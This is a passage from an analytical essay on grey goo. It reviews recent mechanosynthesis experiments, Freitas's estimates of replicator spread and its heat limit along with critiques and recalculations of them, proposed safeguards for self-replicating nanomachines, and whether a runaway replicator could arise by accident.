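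Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70% chance of placing all eight atoms without a mistake. The last step had a lower success rate than the others, but with only 32 trials the difference could be chance. In nine of the 351 attempts, the tool took a hydrogen atom from nearby instead of leaving its carbon. The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. At 93% per pair, about half of attempts to place nine pairs in a row would succeed.

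The structures lasted for days or weeks at 4 kelvin. The main limitation is that nobody can see directly which atoms are present, so the team had to compare its images with simulated ones. The two match closely for the simple pairs. The chain of four is less certain, because no one had reported it before and the simulated image contains a dark line that the real image lacks. Cowie and colleagues attribute the missing line to the limited sharpness of their microscope.

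### Removing silicon

A month later, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, described using the same carbon tool on bare silicon, where almost every atom is ready to react without the protective layer of hydrogen. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others it tore out a silicon atom, and even when the carbon stayed, it could settle in several arrangements. The team could rarely plan more than about five steps in a row.

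Smalley was therefore partly right. Nearby atoms matter a great deal and have to be controlled, but he was wrong that each one needs a finger. In the carbon experiments, the hydrogen layer controlled them by leaving the tool only one convenient place to react.

Blue and colleagues then modified the tool to remove silicon atoms. They replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in 63 of 63 trials at 4 kelvin and in 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen. The team used it to cut an L-shaped hole about ten atoms in size. Once, a loose silicon atom remained on the surface and they removed it, which is a simple kind of error correction.

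The tool succeeded in all 163 trials, but a tool that fails once in every 54 attempts would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. Showing with similar confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100 million would take about 300 million successes without a failure, or nine and a half years of testing at one trial per second.

### How far to trust the results

All these results come from one company with a financial interest in them. Blue and colleagues state that they have filed patents. They say their data are not public because the data are the company's intellectual property, but that they will consider reasonable academic requests. Funding came partly from the Canadian government and partly from the company's owner, the Canadian Bank Note Company.

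Freitas and Merkle co-wrote all three papers. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* treats their involvement as a link to more than twenty years of theory about carbon-placing tools. They are also two of the people who most wanted mechanosynthesis to work, so the reports that it does are not fully independent of its advocates.

The papers are preprints, posted online before other scientists have reviewed them. In July, Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) described the carbon study as pre-publication, and no journal version is known. A CBN researcher had explained in *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) that patent applications had replaced journal articles for years. No outside laboratory is known to have repeated the work.

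*Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026) is the nearest thing to a second check. The researchers made the same pairs of carbon atoms on silicon by a different method, using electrons to strip the hydrogen from small gas molecules. The pairs looked the same under the microscope, which supports the claim that they are carbon. But these researchers also work for CBN, so the check is not independent.

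Still, the work is worth taking seriously because the preprints describe the methods in detail and report the number of failures as well as successes, and because the Japanese experiments had already shown that force can move single silicon atoms. Mechanosynthesis of a few atoms has probably been demonstrated, although the exact success rates still need to be confirmed.

### From 18 atoms to 70 million

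A success rate of 93% sounds high, but a machine needs a great many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one mistake spoils the product, the chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. For 100 steps at 93%,

0.93¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0007,

or about 0.07%. Roughly one attempt in 1,400 would succeed.

Freitas's smallest replicator would contain about 70 million atoms. Suppose that placing each atom takes one step. When the error rate *e* is small, the chance of finishing without a mistake is close to e⁻ⁿᵉ, where the large e is the mathematical constant 2.718. To avoid confusing the two, write the error rate as *r*. An even chance of success then requires

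*n* × *r* = ln 2 ≈ 0.69,

so *r* must be about 0.69 / 70,000,000, or one in 100 million. The carbon tool fails about seven times in 100, which is seven million times too often. Placing two atoms at a time would halve the number of steps, but that hardly changes the picture.

This calculation assumes that nobody corrects mistakes, but a sensible builder would correct them. At the carbon tool's present failure rate, repairing all but about one in seven million of its mistakes would be enough. Cells already do something similar. The enzymes that copy DNA make roughly one mistake in 100,000 letters, but proofreading and later repairs reduce this to about one in a billion. Chemical machinery can therefore be reliable enough. But DNA has only four letters, and a wrong one distorts the molecule in a way that repair enzymes can recognise. A builder working in carbon would need a way to detect and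 undo every kind of mistake that could spoil the machine.

The machine might also work with some atoms out of place. Ribosomes get perhaps one amino acid in several thousand wrong when they build proteins, and cells survive. Nobody knows how many faults a diamond gear or bearing could tolerate, since none has been made from individually placed atoms.

Speed is another problem, because every attempt involves lining up the tool and taking several images. The CBN preprints do not give the time for each transfer, so the ten minutes per atom in the first row of the table is an assumption.

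| Builder | Operations per second | Time for 70 million operations |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope at ten minutes per operation | 0.0017 | about 1,300 years |
| One bacterial ribosome | about 20 | about 40 days |
| Drexler's arm, as calculated | 1,000,000 | 70 seconds |

Drexler's figure has a precedent in chemistry. Carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme in red blood cells, can process about a million carbon dioxide molecules a second. But the enzyme repeats one simple reaction on molecules that drift into it, whereas an assembler's arm would have to move to a new position and often change tools.

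### What nobody has built yet

All of CBN's patterns are essentially flat. The carbon pairs lie on the surface of the silicon, and the chains of four are the first small step towards building upwards. A machine needs solid parts thousands of atoms across in every direction, including interior atoms that no tool can reach once the next layer covers them. The parts would presumably also have to be made of diamond or something equally stiff, and nobody has yet built diamond atom by atom.

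A machine built atom by atom would also need moving parts. Chemists have used ordinary chemistry in flasks to make molecules with wheels and axles, and shared a Nobel Prize for molecular machines in 2016. But no one has used mechanosynthesis to build a working bearing, let alone an arm that could itself carry out mechanosynthesis.

Each of CBN's tools can be used only once. After one gives up its carbon, the operator moves on to a fresh molecule nearby. An assembler would have to reload its tools from raw material, which requires more reactions that must each work almost every time. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle described a set of nine tools that, according to their computer calculations, could build diamond and recharge one another. The tools have not been built and tested as a set.

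A single arm would be too slow to make anything large. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and at a million atoms a second one arm would need 1.6 billion years to place them. Making useful products would require enormous numbers of arms working at once, whereas the CBN microscope carries out one reaction at a time. Drexler usually proposed that the first arms build the others.

Self-copying is the furthest from being achieved. The flat-topped pyramid alone is more than a thousand times wider than the smallest living cells, and it is a tiny part of a microscope that needs pumps, liquid helium, a computer and trained operators. Chemists made the tools in a laboratory. A replicator would have to do the work of all this equipment inside something the size of a bacterium, and also copy itself. The experiments make the atom-by-atom step of grey goo more credible than it was when Drexler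 and Smalley argued about it, but nobody knows yet whether anyone can build a replicator.

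## How fast replicators could spread, and what would stop them

In 2000, Freitas tried to estimate how fast a replicator of the kind Drexler described would spread if it existed. He assumed that the machines worked and looked for anything that would slow them down.

### Unchecked growth

Freitas began with a single machine of 70 million atoms, which would weigh about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. He estimated that all living things contain enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of such machines. To reach that mass, the first machine and its descendants would have to double

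log₂(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 109 times.

Machines that doubled every 20 minutes, as fast bacteria do, would use up all living matter in about 36 hours. After the first 24 hours, they would together weigh only about 8 tonnes, a little more than a large elephant.

This calculation, like Drexler's for a bottle of chemicals, assumes that supplies never run short. Bacteria have been able to double this quickly for a very long time without covering the Earth.

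Freitas thought replicators might copy themselves in 100 seconds, much faster than any bacterium, and could then consume the biosphere in two or three hours. He assumed that each machine had two of Drexler's robotic arms, each performing a million operations per second. The arms would need 35 seconds to place all the atoms in a copy, leaving about a minute for the other steps.

The 100-second figure is a guess about machines that don't exist, and it is very little time for a machine in the open, which would also have to find and digest its food and correct its mistakes. Drexler estimated that a manufacturing system would take about 1,000 seconds to make its own mass. The bacterium with the minimal genome takes two to three hours to double, even in a rich broth. Freitas also considered a replication time of one second, but he thought it probably unachievable because arms moving that fast would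 overheat and make more errors.

### Getting from place to place

However fast the machines multiplied, they would have to reach new food. Freitas assumed that they would drift with the wind at about 10 metres per second. If *N* groups start at evenly spaced sites, the time they need to cover a planet of radius *R* at speed *v* is at least roughly

*t* = √(4π*R*² / *N*) / *v*.

Dispersal from one site would take about a month. That falls to three days with 100 sites, six hours with 10,000 and 40 minutes with a million. Dispersal would therefore hardly delay an attacker who could place machines worldwide beforehand, but it would delay an outbreak that began in one place.

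A swarm that starts in one place may also stop doubling. Once the machines in the middle have used up the material around them, only those at the edge can still copy themselves. If the edge advances by a kilometre a day, the swarm covers about 3 square kilometres after one day, 314 after ten days and 31,400 after a hundred. That is fast, but much slower than doubling every few minutes. Wind could carry some machines ahead of the edge to start new colonies, much as sparks spread a forest fire, so the true rate would probably lie between steady advance and constant doubling.

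### Fuel and scarce elements

By Freitas's figures, a square metre of land has about 10 kilograms of living matter on average, and each kilogram contains about 10 megajoules (MJ) of usable chemical energy. That makes 100 MJ per square metre, roughly what strong sunlight delivers in ten days. Burning all living matter would use only about 0.5% of the oxygen in the air, so oxygen would not run out.

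Replicators might run out of fuel before they ran out of carbon. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machinery would use about 100 MJ. Without energy from sunlight, replicators would have to burn about 10 kilograms of living matter to build each kilogram, although 4 or 5 kilograms would contain enough carbon for it. They could therefore turn less than half of the available carbon into new machines. This limit would not save the biosphere, because they would burn the rest.

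Other elements, such as sulphur, are scarcer. Drexler's designs for individual parts contain up to 8% sulphur by weight, but living matter contains only about 0.2%. A machine with 8% sulphur would have to process about 40 kilograms of living matter for each kilogram it built. Freitas estimates that this could make replication take 41 times longer, increasing it from 100 seconds, for example, to more than an hour. But this limit applies only to those designs. An engineer could choose parts that need less sulphur, and seawater contains plenty of it.

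Very slow machines would also have to eat living matter faster than plants could replace it. Freitas estimated that this would require removing between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year.

### The heat limit

Freitas thought waste heat was a tighter limit than any of these. Every working machine gives off heat, and enough of them would warm the planet. Human industry faces the same limit. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) quotes a warning by the climatologist Mikhail Budyko that if energy use kept growing at the rate of his day, the heat it released would rival what Earth receives from the Sun within two hundred years.

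A planet warms up until it radiates energy as fast as it receives it. Freitas wrote this balance as

*P*(machines) + *P*(sunlight) = 4π*R*²*εσT*⁴,

where *T* is the temperature of the surface in kelvin, *R* is the Earth's radius and *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiated heat. The emissivity *ε* measures how well the surface radiates. Freitas set it at 0.97, the value for soot. He took sunlight as 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, which gives a temperature of 281 K without any machines.

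Since half of the machines appear in the last doubling, that is when they release the most heat. If they give off an amount of energy *E* during that doubling and must not warm the planet above *T*, the doubling has to last at least

*t* = *E* / (2.8 × 10⁷ × *T*⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷) seconds.

Suppose that the limit is 285 K, or 4 °C of warming. *T*⁴ is then about 6.6 × 10⁹, so the Earth radiates about 1.85 × 10¹⁷ watts. After subtracting sunlight, about 10¹⁶ watts remain for the machines. That is roughly 500 times humanity's present energy use. Freitas put *E* at 5 × 10²³ joules, so

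*t* = 5 × 10²³ / 10¹⁶ = 5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 20 months. This is the figure in the paper's abstract, and it sounds reassuring because people could do a great deal in 20 months.

### Checking the last doubling

The physics in this calculation is sound, but the energy is much too high. Freitas reached 5 × 10²³ joules by multiplying 100 MJ by 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, his estimate for all living matter. But the 100 MJ applies to each kilogram of machinery, and the last doubling would produce only about 0.6 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of it. The right figure is

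0.6 × 10¹⁵ × 100 million = 6 × 10²² joules,

about one-eighth of his. By his own estimate, burning everything alive would release only about 10²³ joules, so his figure is about five times the energy available from the machines' food. They could get more from sunlight, but sunlight is already in the heat balance and would not warm the planet a second time.

With the smaller figure, the last doubling at 285 K takes about ten weeks instead of 20 months. In 2018 the biologists Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, half as much as Freitas assumed. The time is proportional to the amount of living matter, so with their estimate it falls to about five weeks.

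An omission in the abstract works in the other direction. The machines would already be producing as much heat as the limit allows during several earlier doublings. Each of these produces half as many machines as the next, and therefore takes half as long, so the total is

*t* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2*t*.

In the body of his paper, Freitas gives a total of about seven months for machines that stay below 300 K. The 20-month figure in the abstract covers only the last doubling. By his method, the whole heat-limited phase would take more than three years. With the corrected energy figure and the newer estimate of the amount of living matter, it would take about ten weeks.

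The table gives the length of the last doubling for three temperature limits. Drexler thought that machines working in nearly reversible steps might give off as little as 0.1 MJ of heat per kilogram, although nobody has designed one.

| Highest temperature | Freitas, 100 MJ/kg | Freitas, 0.1 MJ/kg | Recalculated, 100 MJ/kg | Recalculated, 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12 °C) | about 20 months | 14 hours | 5 weeks | 50 minutes |
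| 300 K (27 °C) | 4 months | 3 hours | 7 days | 10 minutes |
| 373 K (100 °C) | 12 days | 17 minutes | 23 hours | 80 seconds |

In the last case, heat would no longer be the main constraint, because the machines would need 100 seconds to copy themselves anyway.

Freitas also ignored the roughly 30% of sunlight that the Earth reflects and the greenhouse gases that trap heat. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), which estimates when human energy use would heat the Earth to the boiling point of water, accounts for the reflection. Including both reflection and greenhouse gases would make Freitas's times for 4 °C of warming about 40% longer, a small correction compared with the effect of changing the temperature limit or the heat released per kilogram.

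### Heat in one forest

The global calculation assumes that the machines are spread evenly over the planet, but a swarm in one forest would overheat long before the rest of the world warmed up. If it consumed 10 kilograms of living matter per square metre in an hour and released all 100 MJ of usable energy, it would produce about 28,000 watts per square metre. If the heat escaped only by radiation, the ground would reach about 570 °C, and the forest would burn before the machines could consume it. Released over ten days, the same energy would average about 116 watts per square metre, less than the average heat from the Sun.

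Machines that released this much energy could therefore destroy a forest in days but not in an hour. Machines that worked very efficiently, or left most of the energy in the sludge, could go faster.

### What Freitas assumed about the machines

The equation gives a minimum time for any temperature and any amount of heat per kilogram, but Freitas chose both values. The programmer Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected to both choices soon after the paper appeared. The 20-month case assumes that the machines never warm the planet by more than 4 °C, which makes sense only if their designer wants them to escape notice. Finney thought this absurd because people would notice the loss of New York whatever the global temperature.

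Finney also thought 100 MJ per kilogram was too high for machines designed to stay hidden, because one of the designer's main aims would be to limit the heat they gave off. If they gave off 10 MJ per kilogram, Freitas's seven months would shrink to about three weeks. With the corrected energy and the newer estimate of living matter, the time would be about 32 hours.

Bacteria give some support to Finney's objection because they copy themselves with far less waste heat than Freitas assumed. A dividing *E. coli* releases about 1.5 billionths of a joule of heat, by England's estimate, and weighs roughly a trillionth of a gram, which works out to about 1.5 MJ per kilogram. The comparison is not exact, because *E. coli* in a rich broth gets many of its ingredients ready-made and does not build diamond, which stores a lot of energy.

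McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, raised a different objection, that the machines could kill living things without turning all of them into more machines. Felling a tree takes much less energy than burning it, and McCluskey imagined machines that converted 10% of the living matter around them and stored the other 90% for later. Destruction could then spread about ten times faster than Freitas's heat limit suggests. This is the most damaging of the objections, because it applies even if Freitas was right about the heat released per kilogram. The speed limit would depend on how much energy the machines need to kill living things, and nobody has calculated that.

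### Machines in the sea and the air

Freitas also considered machines that multiply elsewhere before they attack life on land. In his "gray plankton" scenario, they grow on the seabed, using methane stored there and carbon dioxide dissolved in the water. Those two sources hold more than ten times as much carbon as all living things. He thought people could detect the machines when they weighed only 20,000 tonnes in total, because their heat would warm the bottom 100 metres of water by about 1 °C.

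This is too optimistic. The warming he describes requires only 0.005 watts per square metre, but by his own figures ten times as much heat flows out of the Earth. By the same formula, that natural heat would warm the bottom 100 metres of water by 10 °C. Currents prevent this by mixing the water and carrying the heat away. They would carry away the machines' heat too, so the machines could become far more numerous before a thermometer could detect their heat.

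The "gray dust" scenario involves machines that float in the air, build themselves from its gases and run on sunlight. Freitas calculated that they would need a thick shield against ultraviolet light, which would make the smallest practical machine about half a micrometre across. It would copy itself in about 46 minutes. The dust could block the Sun in two days, with three and a half hours between 1% dimming and full darkness. After that, growth would slow sharply because the machines would shade each other.

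The two-day estimate assumes that the machines start out evenly spread around the world, although Freitas estimated that wind would need about a month to carry them that far from one site. He also assumed constant sunlight. If the machines worked only eight hours a day, two days would become six. The three and a half hours of warning would also be somewhat longer if night fell during that time.

A third kind, "gray lichen", would build itself from rock. The supply of sunlight would limit its growth, and Freitas estimated that it would need at least 2.6 years to weigh as much as all living things. According to *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015), if any of these scenarios had happened on another planet, astronomers would see a large amount of dust with grains of one size.

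### Whether early warning would be enough

Freitas concluded that careful monitoring would detect every kind of outbreak early enough for people to stop it. His claim about detection is fairly strong for fast machines on land. If one tonne of them copies itself every 1,000 seconds and releases 100 MJ for each kilogram it builds, it gives off 100 megawatts, as much as a small power station. A satellite with an infrared camera could see that. A tonne that doubles once a day gives off only about 1.2 megawatts, roughly the heat of a large bonfire, and the satellite would have to distinguish it from every real fire.

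After that, people would have to act quickly, because one tonne needs about 40 more doublings to reach 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. If nothing slowed them down, these would take about 11 hours at 1,000 seconds each, or 40 days at one a day. Waste heat and wind would slow the fast case, but Freitas's figure of 20 months is still a misleading guide to how long people would have to respond.

McCluskey pointed out that detecting a danger early doesn't always stop it, and gave AIDS, wildfires and military invasions as examples. Freitas's answer was that defenders would have tiny machines of their own. They could make them in advance, the machines would not need to copy themselves, and destroying something complicated is usually easier than building it. He calculated that the defenders could hold an outbreak steady if

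*M*(defenders) ≥ (*t* / *τ*) × *M*(attackers),

where *M* is mass, *τ* is the attackers' replication time and *t* is the time a defending machine takes to find and disable one attacker. If *t* is 10 seconds and *τ* is 100 seconds, one tonne of defenders can hold back 10 tonnes of attackers. Freitas expected *t* to be much shorter than *τ*. But if a defender needs a whole day to find its target, holding back the same 10 tonnes takes 8,640 tonnes of defenders. The outcome depends mainly on how hard the attackers are to find, and Freitas had no evidence about that.

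The defences he described would be enormous. To clear dust from the air, people would launch 88 kilograms of tiny machines from each of a million sites, which would spread a net over the planet and sweep the atmosphere in about a day. To protect living things, 10²¹ machines would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year, spending 100 seconds on each. They would use about 10 gigawatts, the output of roughly ten nuclear reactors.

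Finney pointed out that these defenders were far more advanced than the machines they were meant to fight. The defenders could safely enter any cell in the world, while the attackers wasted more energy than green plants do. Finney thought grey goo could destroy the world ten times over before anyone finished building such a system. Freitas's conclusion therefore holds only if the defence is ready before the first attack.

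People might also refuse to build the shield. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had publicised the danger of grey goo, called such a shield "outlandishly dangerous". Freitas and Merkle replied that a ban on research would probably fail, and would mainly hold back the responsible groups working on defence. Their reply is a good reason to study ways of detecting replicators, but it does not show that putting 10²¹ machines into living cells would be safe.

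### Whether cells are already close to the limit

Even if people did nothing to stop them, the machines would have to compete with bacteria for food. A cubic metre of soil can contain 10¹⁵ bacteria. Drexler expected artificial replicators to outcompete them, but some sceptics think cells are already close to the best that chemistry allows.

Some of their arguments are about materials. A machine that needs a lot of a rare element can grow only as fast as it finds more, just as a shortage of iron limits plankton in parts of the ocean. A bare metal part this small would soon corrode, because it has so much surface for its volume. Melting and casting parts would not work, since something that small cannot stay much hotter than its surroundings.

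Besides the sticking that Jones expected, a machine with a vacuum inside would have another problem. Some gas would enter with every piece of food, and pumping the gas out would take energy that a bacterium doesn't need to use. A diamond shell would also be very hard to take apart, so it is unclear how a machine inside one would grow and divide.

The sceptics' most ambitious argument is that a rigid-armed replicator would need so much of a cell's machinery that it would be a cell itself. Many enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, change shape as they grip a molecule, help it to react and let it go. A rigid arm cannot do this, so the machine would still need flexible enzymes to prepare its ingredients and supply its energy. It would also need ribosomes to make them, and with both in place the arms would be unnecessary.

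CBN's tools placed carbon atoms without enzymes, which is evidence against part of this argument, but they did so only in extreme cold and with ingredients that chemists had prepared. In a later proposal for defences against grey goo, Freitas acknowledged that the danger depends on assemblers working at room temperature, reliably enough to copy themselves for many generations without errors.

A defender of Drexler can also reply that the sceptics tend to consider one change at a time. For example, electricity or moving rods could carry energy into a vacuum without letting gas in, and a machine could break down raw material in a wet compartment and build its parts in a dry one. Both suggestions are reasonable, but each adds something the machine must also copy.

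Ribosomes limit how fast living cells can multiply. The protein in a bacterial ribosome contains about 7,500 amino acids, and a ribosome joins about 20 per second, so it needs about six minutes to make the protein for another ribosome. Even a cell that made nothing else could not double faster than that. An arm that worked at Drexler's speed would not have this limit. Whether it could work that fast outdoors is one of the main questions the two sides would need to answer.

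### Proteins and diamond

Yudkowsky has argued for years that evolution missed better designs. He often says that weak forces hold proteins together, "static cling, basically", while machines could use the strong covalent bonds found in diamond. Critics with training in physics and chemistry objected that this is wrong as stated. A protein is a long chain of atoms joined by covalent bonds. Much weaker attractions fold the chain into shape, although extra covalent bonds also help hold some proteins together.

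In the discussion under *why yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, Yudkowsky replied that a material's strength depends on its weakest links, just as steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. This explains well why a diamond blade cuts skin, but he admitted that it does not work for bone. The bonds in bone mineral can be as strong as those in diamond, and he thought bone was weaker mainly because of its irregular structure.

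Strength is also different from toughness, which measures how well a material resists cracking. Another participant in the discussion looked up the figures and found that ordinary diamond scores about 2 for toughness and bone between 2 and 4. Some artificial diamonds score over 26. A physicist in the same discussion thought the best carbon composite would outperform biological materials, but by less than a factor of ten, which is a much smaller gap than a comparison of single bonds suggests.

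Yudkowsky's better argument is that evolution can keep a change only if it is useful at once, or at least not too harmful. A wheel and its bearing are useless without each other, so evolution has rarely produced either, though the rotating tail of a bacterium shows how useful a wheel can be. An engineer can design both parts together. Evolution may have missed many good designs for this reason, and mirror bacteria are probably a workable design that it never produced.

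This makes it unsafe to assume that nothing could outdo a bacterium, but it doesn't show that a stiff machine would be better at what matters for grey goo. Weak bonds often help a cell, because they let an enzyme release what it has made. A strong machine could also lose the competition for food if it copied itself more slowly. If bacteria double every 20 minutes and machines every hour, then after ten hours each original bacterium has about a million times as many descendants as each original machine.

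Like mirror bacteria, a slow replicator can still succeed if little else can eat it. Trees grow far more slowly than bacteria, but they make up much of the living matter on land, partly because wood is hard to digest. A diamond machine would be even harder to digest. It might spread slowly for years if it could feed itself and nothing could break it down. But nobody has produced a design detailed enough to compare with a real microbe, so we don't know whether such machines could spread in the wild.

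## Whether a runaway replicator could arise by accident

Even if a replicator could live in the wild, somebody or something would have to build the first one. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler feared that this might happen by mistake, and wrote that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers." Each of his assemblers would be self-contained, so a single one that escaped from a laboratory might start a colony.

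Drexler gave up this picture in June 2004 in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper in the journal *Nanotechnology* that he wrote with Chris Phoenix, director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. He still thought the laws of physics allow runaway replicators, according to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a press release about the paper. But he and Phoenix argued that manufacturing things atom by atom doesn't require such machines, so nobody would make one while trying to do something else.

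### Factories that stay where they are

Phoenix and Drexler proposed replacing the free-floating assemblers with a desktop factory. Its tiny arms would be fixed in place, like the robots on a car assembly line. They would get their power, instructions and purified chemicals from outside, so an arm that came loose could do nothing.

Drexler had already designed such a factory in 1992. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it would take in a solution of small organic molecules and pass them through ten stages, each using larger machines than the last to assemble larger parts. After about an hour, it would deliver a product weighing about a kilogram.

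A factory could also make more factories. Phoenix calculated that one able to copy itself in a day could yield a billion in a month, according to Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with him (2014). That is thirty doublings, the same kind of growth that makes grey goo frightening. But if each factory weighed a kilogram, a billion would contain a million tonnes of purified chemicals, and the growth would stop whenever people stopped delivering the chemicals.

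The first arms could also multiply while depending on outside support. In a scheme called exponential assembly, two flat surfaces face each other, and an arm on one builds an arm on the other. Those two arms build two more, the four build another four, and so on until the surfaces are full. The arms need ready-made parts, power and control signals from outside at every step.

A replicator in the open would have to carry or find everything that people supply to a factory:

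| Need | Factory | Replicator in the open |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material | people deliver purified chemicals | must find food and break it down |
| Instructions | an outside computer sends them | carries a full blueprint and a computer |
| Power | a cable | food or sunlight |
| Protection | the casing | its own shell |
| Movement | none | must reach new food |

These extra abilities would be hard to engineer and would not improve the factory's products. A printer that felled trees and made its own paper would be bulkier and slower than an ordinary printer, and no better at printing. This part of Phoenix and Drexler's argument is sound if the factory can work, though nobody has shown that it can.

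They also claimed that nobody would have an incentive to build anything like a runaway replicator, but this is less certain. Some jobs have to be done outdoors, and a machine that multiplied on the spot would save its owner the cost of making and delivering billions of them. Companies have already wanted organisms that could do this. In 1981 General Electric patented a microbe engineered to eat oil, which people hoped would clean up spills.

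Freitas and Merkle answer that people could release simpler, factory-made devices that cannot copy themselves. That would work well in medicine, where a doctor can inject as many devices as the patient needs, but it is less convincing for cleaning up a polluted ocean. The most plausible accident therefore begins with someone deliberately building a machine to copy itself outdoors, within limits that later fail.

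### Safeguards

Proposals to prevent such an accident go back to *Engines of Creation*, in which Drexler described a sealed laboratory for assemblers. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* explains the idea by comparing sizes. A wall one centimetre thick is 10,000 times the length of a one-micrometre machine, so the equivalent for a person would be a wall about 17 kilometres thick. But a machine that could dig forward by its own length every 1,000 seconds would get through the one-centimetre wall in about four months.

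In February 1999 Drexler, Merkle and others met in Monterey, California, to draft safety guidelines for the field. Their first rule for developers was that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces, list several ways to prevent this, three of which are especially important.

The first safeguard is to broadcast the instructions instead of storing them in the machine. An outside computer sends each step as an acoustic, electrical or chemical signal, so a machine that drifted out of range would stop building. A faulty broadcast could make every machine go wrong at once, but the operators could turn the broadcast off. A thief who stole a machine would also need the instructions, which the operators could encrypt. However, broadcasting would not stop an engineer who has the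 instructions from building a version that stores them.

Another safeguard is to make the machine depend on a "vitamin", a fuel or part that does not exist in nature. The best evidence that this works comes from bacteria. In 2015 researchers at Yale altered *E. coli* so that some of its essential proteins needed a synthetic amino acid. When they tried to grow about 100 billion of the cells without it, none grew. However, 100 billion *E. coli* weigh only about a tenth of a gram, and an industrial spill could contain far more.

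A "vitamin", meaning a substance that an assembler needs but cannot make, would stop a thief only if it was hard to obtain. Freitas and Merkle suggest that an assembler should get its carbon from simple hydrocarbons such as acetylene or butane, so that it would not compete with living things. Such a machine could not consume a forest, but butane is present in natural gas and sold in cigarette lighters. Someone who understood the design might also change it to use a more common substance, although this could require a lot of new machinery.

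The third proposal applies to machines that do carry a blueprint. The designer encrypts the blueprint so that changing any one digit turns the whole decoded version into nonsense. A machine that inherited a copying error could then build nothing. Encryption would also make it harder for a thief to alter the design, but no harder to run the machine unaltered. Since the machine must be able to decode its own blueprint, a skilled thief might find the key inside it. Encryption doesn't restrict the original designer, who has the unencrypted version.

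Freitas and Merkle argue that designers could add dozens of safeguards and make the probability of a malfunction as low as they wish. This is true only if the safeguards fail independently. If three safeguards each fail once in 1,000 cases, independent failures would defeat all three once in a billion. But if there is also a one in 100,000 chance that somebody removes all three on purpose, the total risk is about one in 100,000, and a fourth safeguard that the same person could remove would hardly reduce it.

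Nobody has tested any of these safeguards on an artificial replicator of the kind Drexler imagined, because no such replicator exists. The safeguards are also voluntary. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) asks researchers, companies and governments to score their own compliance from 0 to 5. Jacobstein acknowledges that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls.

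### Whether copying errors could start evolution

A harmless replicator might also become dangerous by evolving, as bacteria do when they become resistant to antibiotics. For this to happen, some copying errors must leave a machine that still works and passes the change on to its copies. If the change also helps it multiply, its descendants will become more common.

Organisms often survive such errors. Many single-letter changes to DNA don't affect the protein, because several three-letter sequences stand for the same amino acid. An enzyme can often work with one amino acid replaced. Engineered machines usually tolerate errors much less well. A gear with one extra tooth may jam the gearbox, and a computer program with one wrong character may not run.

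An artificial replicator can evolve if its design tolerates errors. Around 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray wrote a self-copying computer program 80 instructions long and let it make occasional mistakes. Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared that copied themselves using their neighbours' code. Ray had made this possible by inventing a programming language in which a random change would often produce another working program.

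A designer who wanted to prevent evolution could do the opposite. Suppose that each machine calculates a 128-digit binary checksum from its blueprint before it builds anything, and stops if the result is not what it should be. A random error would go unnoticed about once in 2¹²⁸ cases, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. By Freitas's figures, replicators that had consumed the whole biosphere would number about

1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ ≈ 7 × 10³².

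Even if every one of these machines had an error in its blueprint, the expected number of unnoticed errors would be

7 × 10³² / 3.4 × 10³⁸ ≈ 0.000002.

If the checking device in one machine broke, that machine might pass on a faulty blueprint, but its offspring would usually have working devices, so they would stop. Designers therefore seem able to prevent evolution through copying errors if they make the effort.

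A factory would be safer still, because it would have to acquire many new abilities. For example, a factory that can use only purified chemicals would have to become able both to reach leaves and to digest them, and neither ability would be an advantage without the other. Phoenix concludes in The Kurzweil Library's *Worse Than Gray Goo* that a factory could not turn into grey goo by accidental mutation. Freitas also considered it highly unlikely that grey goo would emerge by accident.

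The argument doesn't apply to a machine that already feeds itself outdoors. Such a machine might need only one change to become a runaway replicator, such as losing a switch that limits how often it copies itself. Natural selection would favour that change, because the machines without the switch would soon outnumber the others. This is a good reason to ban foraging replicators even when their makers mean well.

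### Joy's warning and the Royal Society's report

The fear of an accident reached a wide public in April 2000, when *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy repeated Drexler's warnings from 1986 and added, in a passage that the Foresight Institute has reproduced, that grey goo could result from a simple laboratory accident. World Wide Words reported that he even said people ought not to pursue some areas of research.

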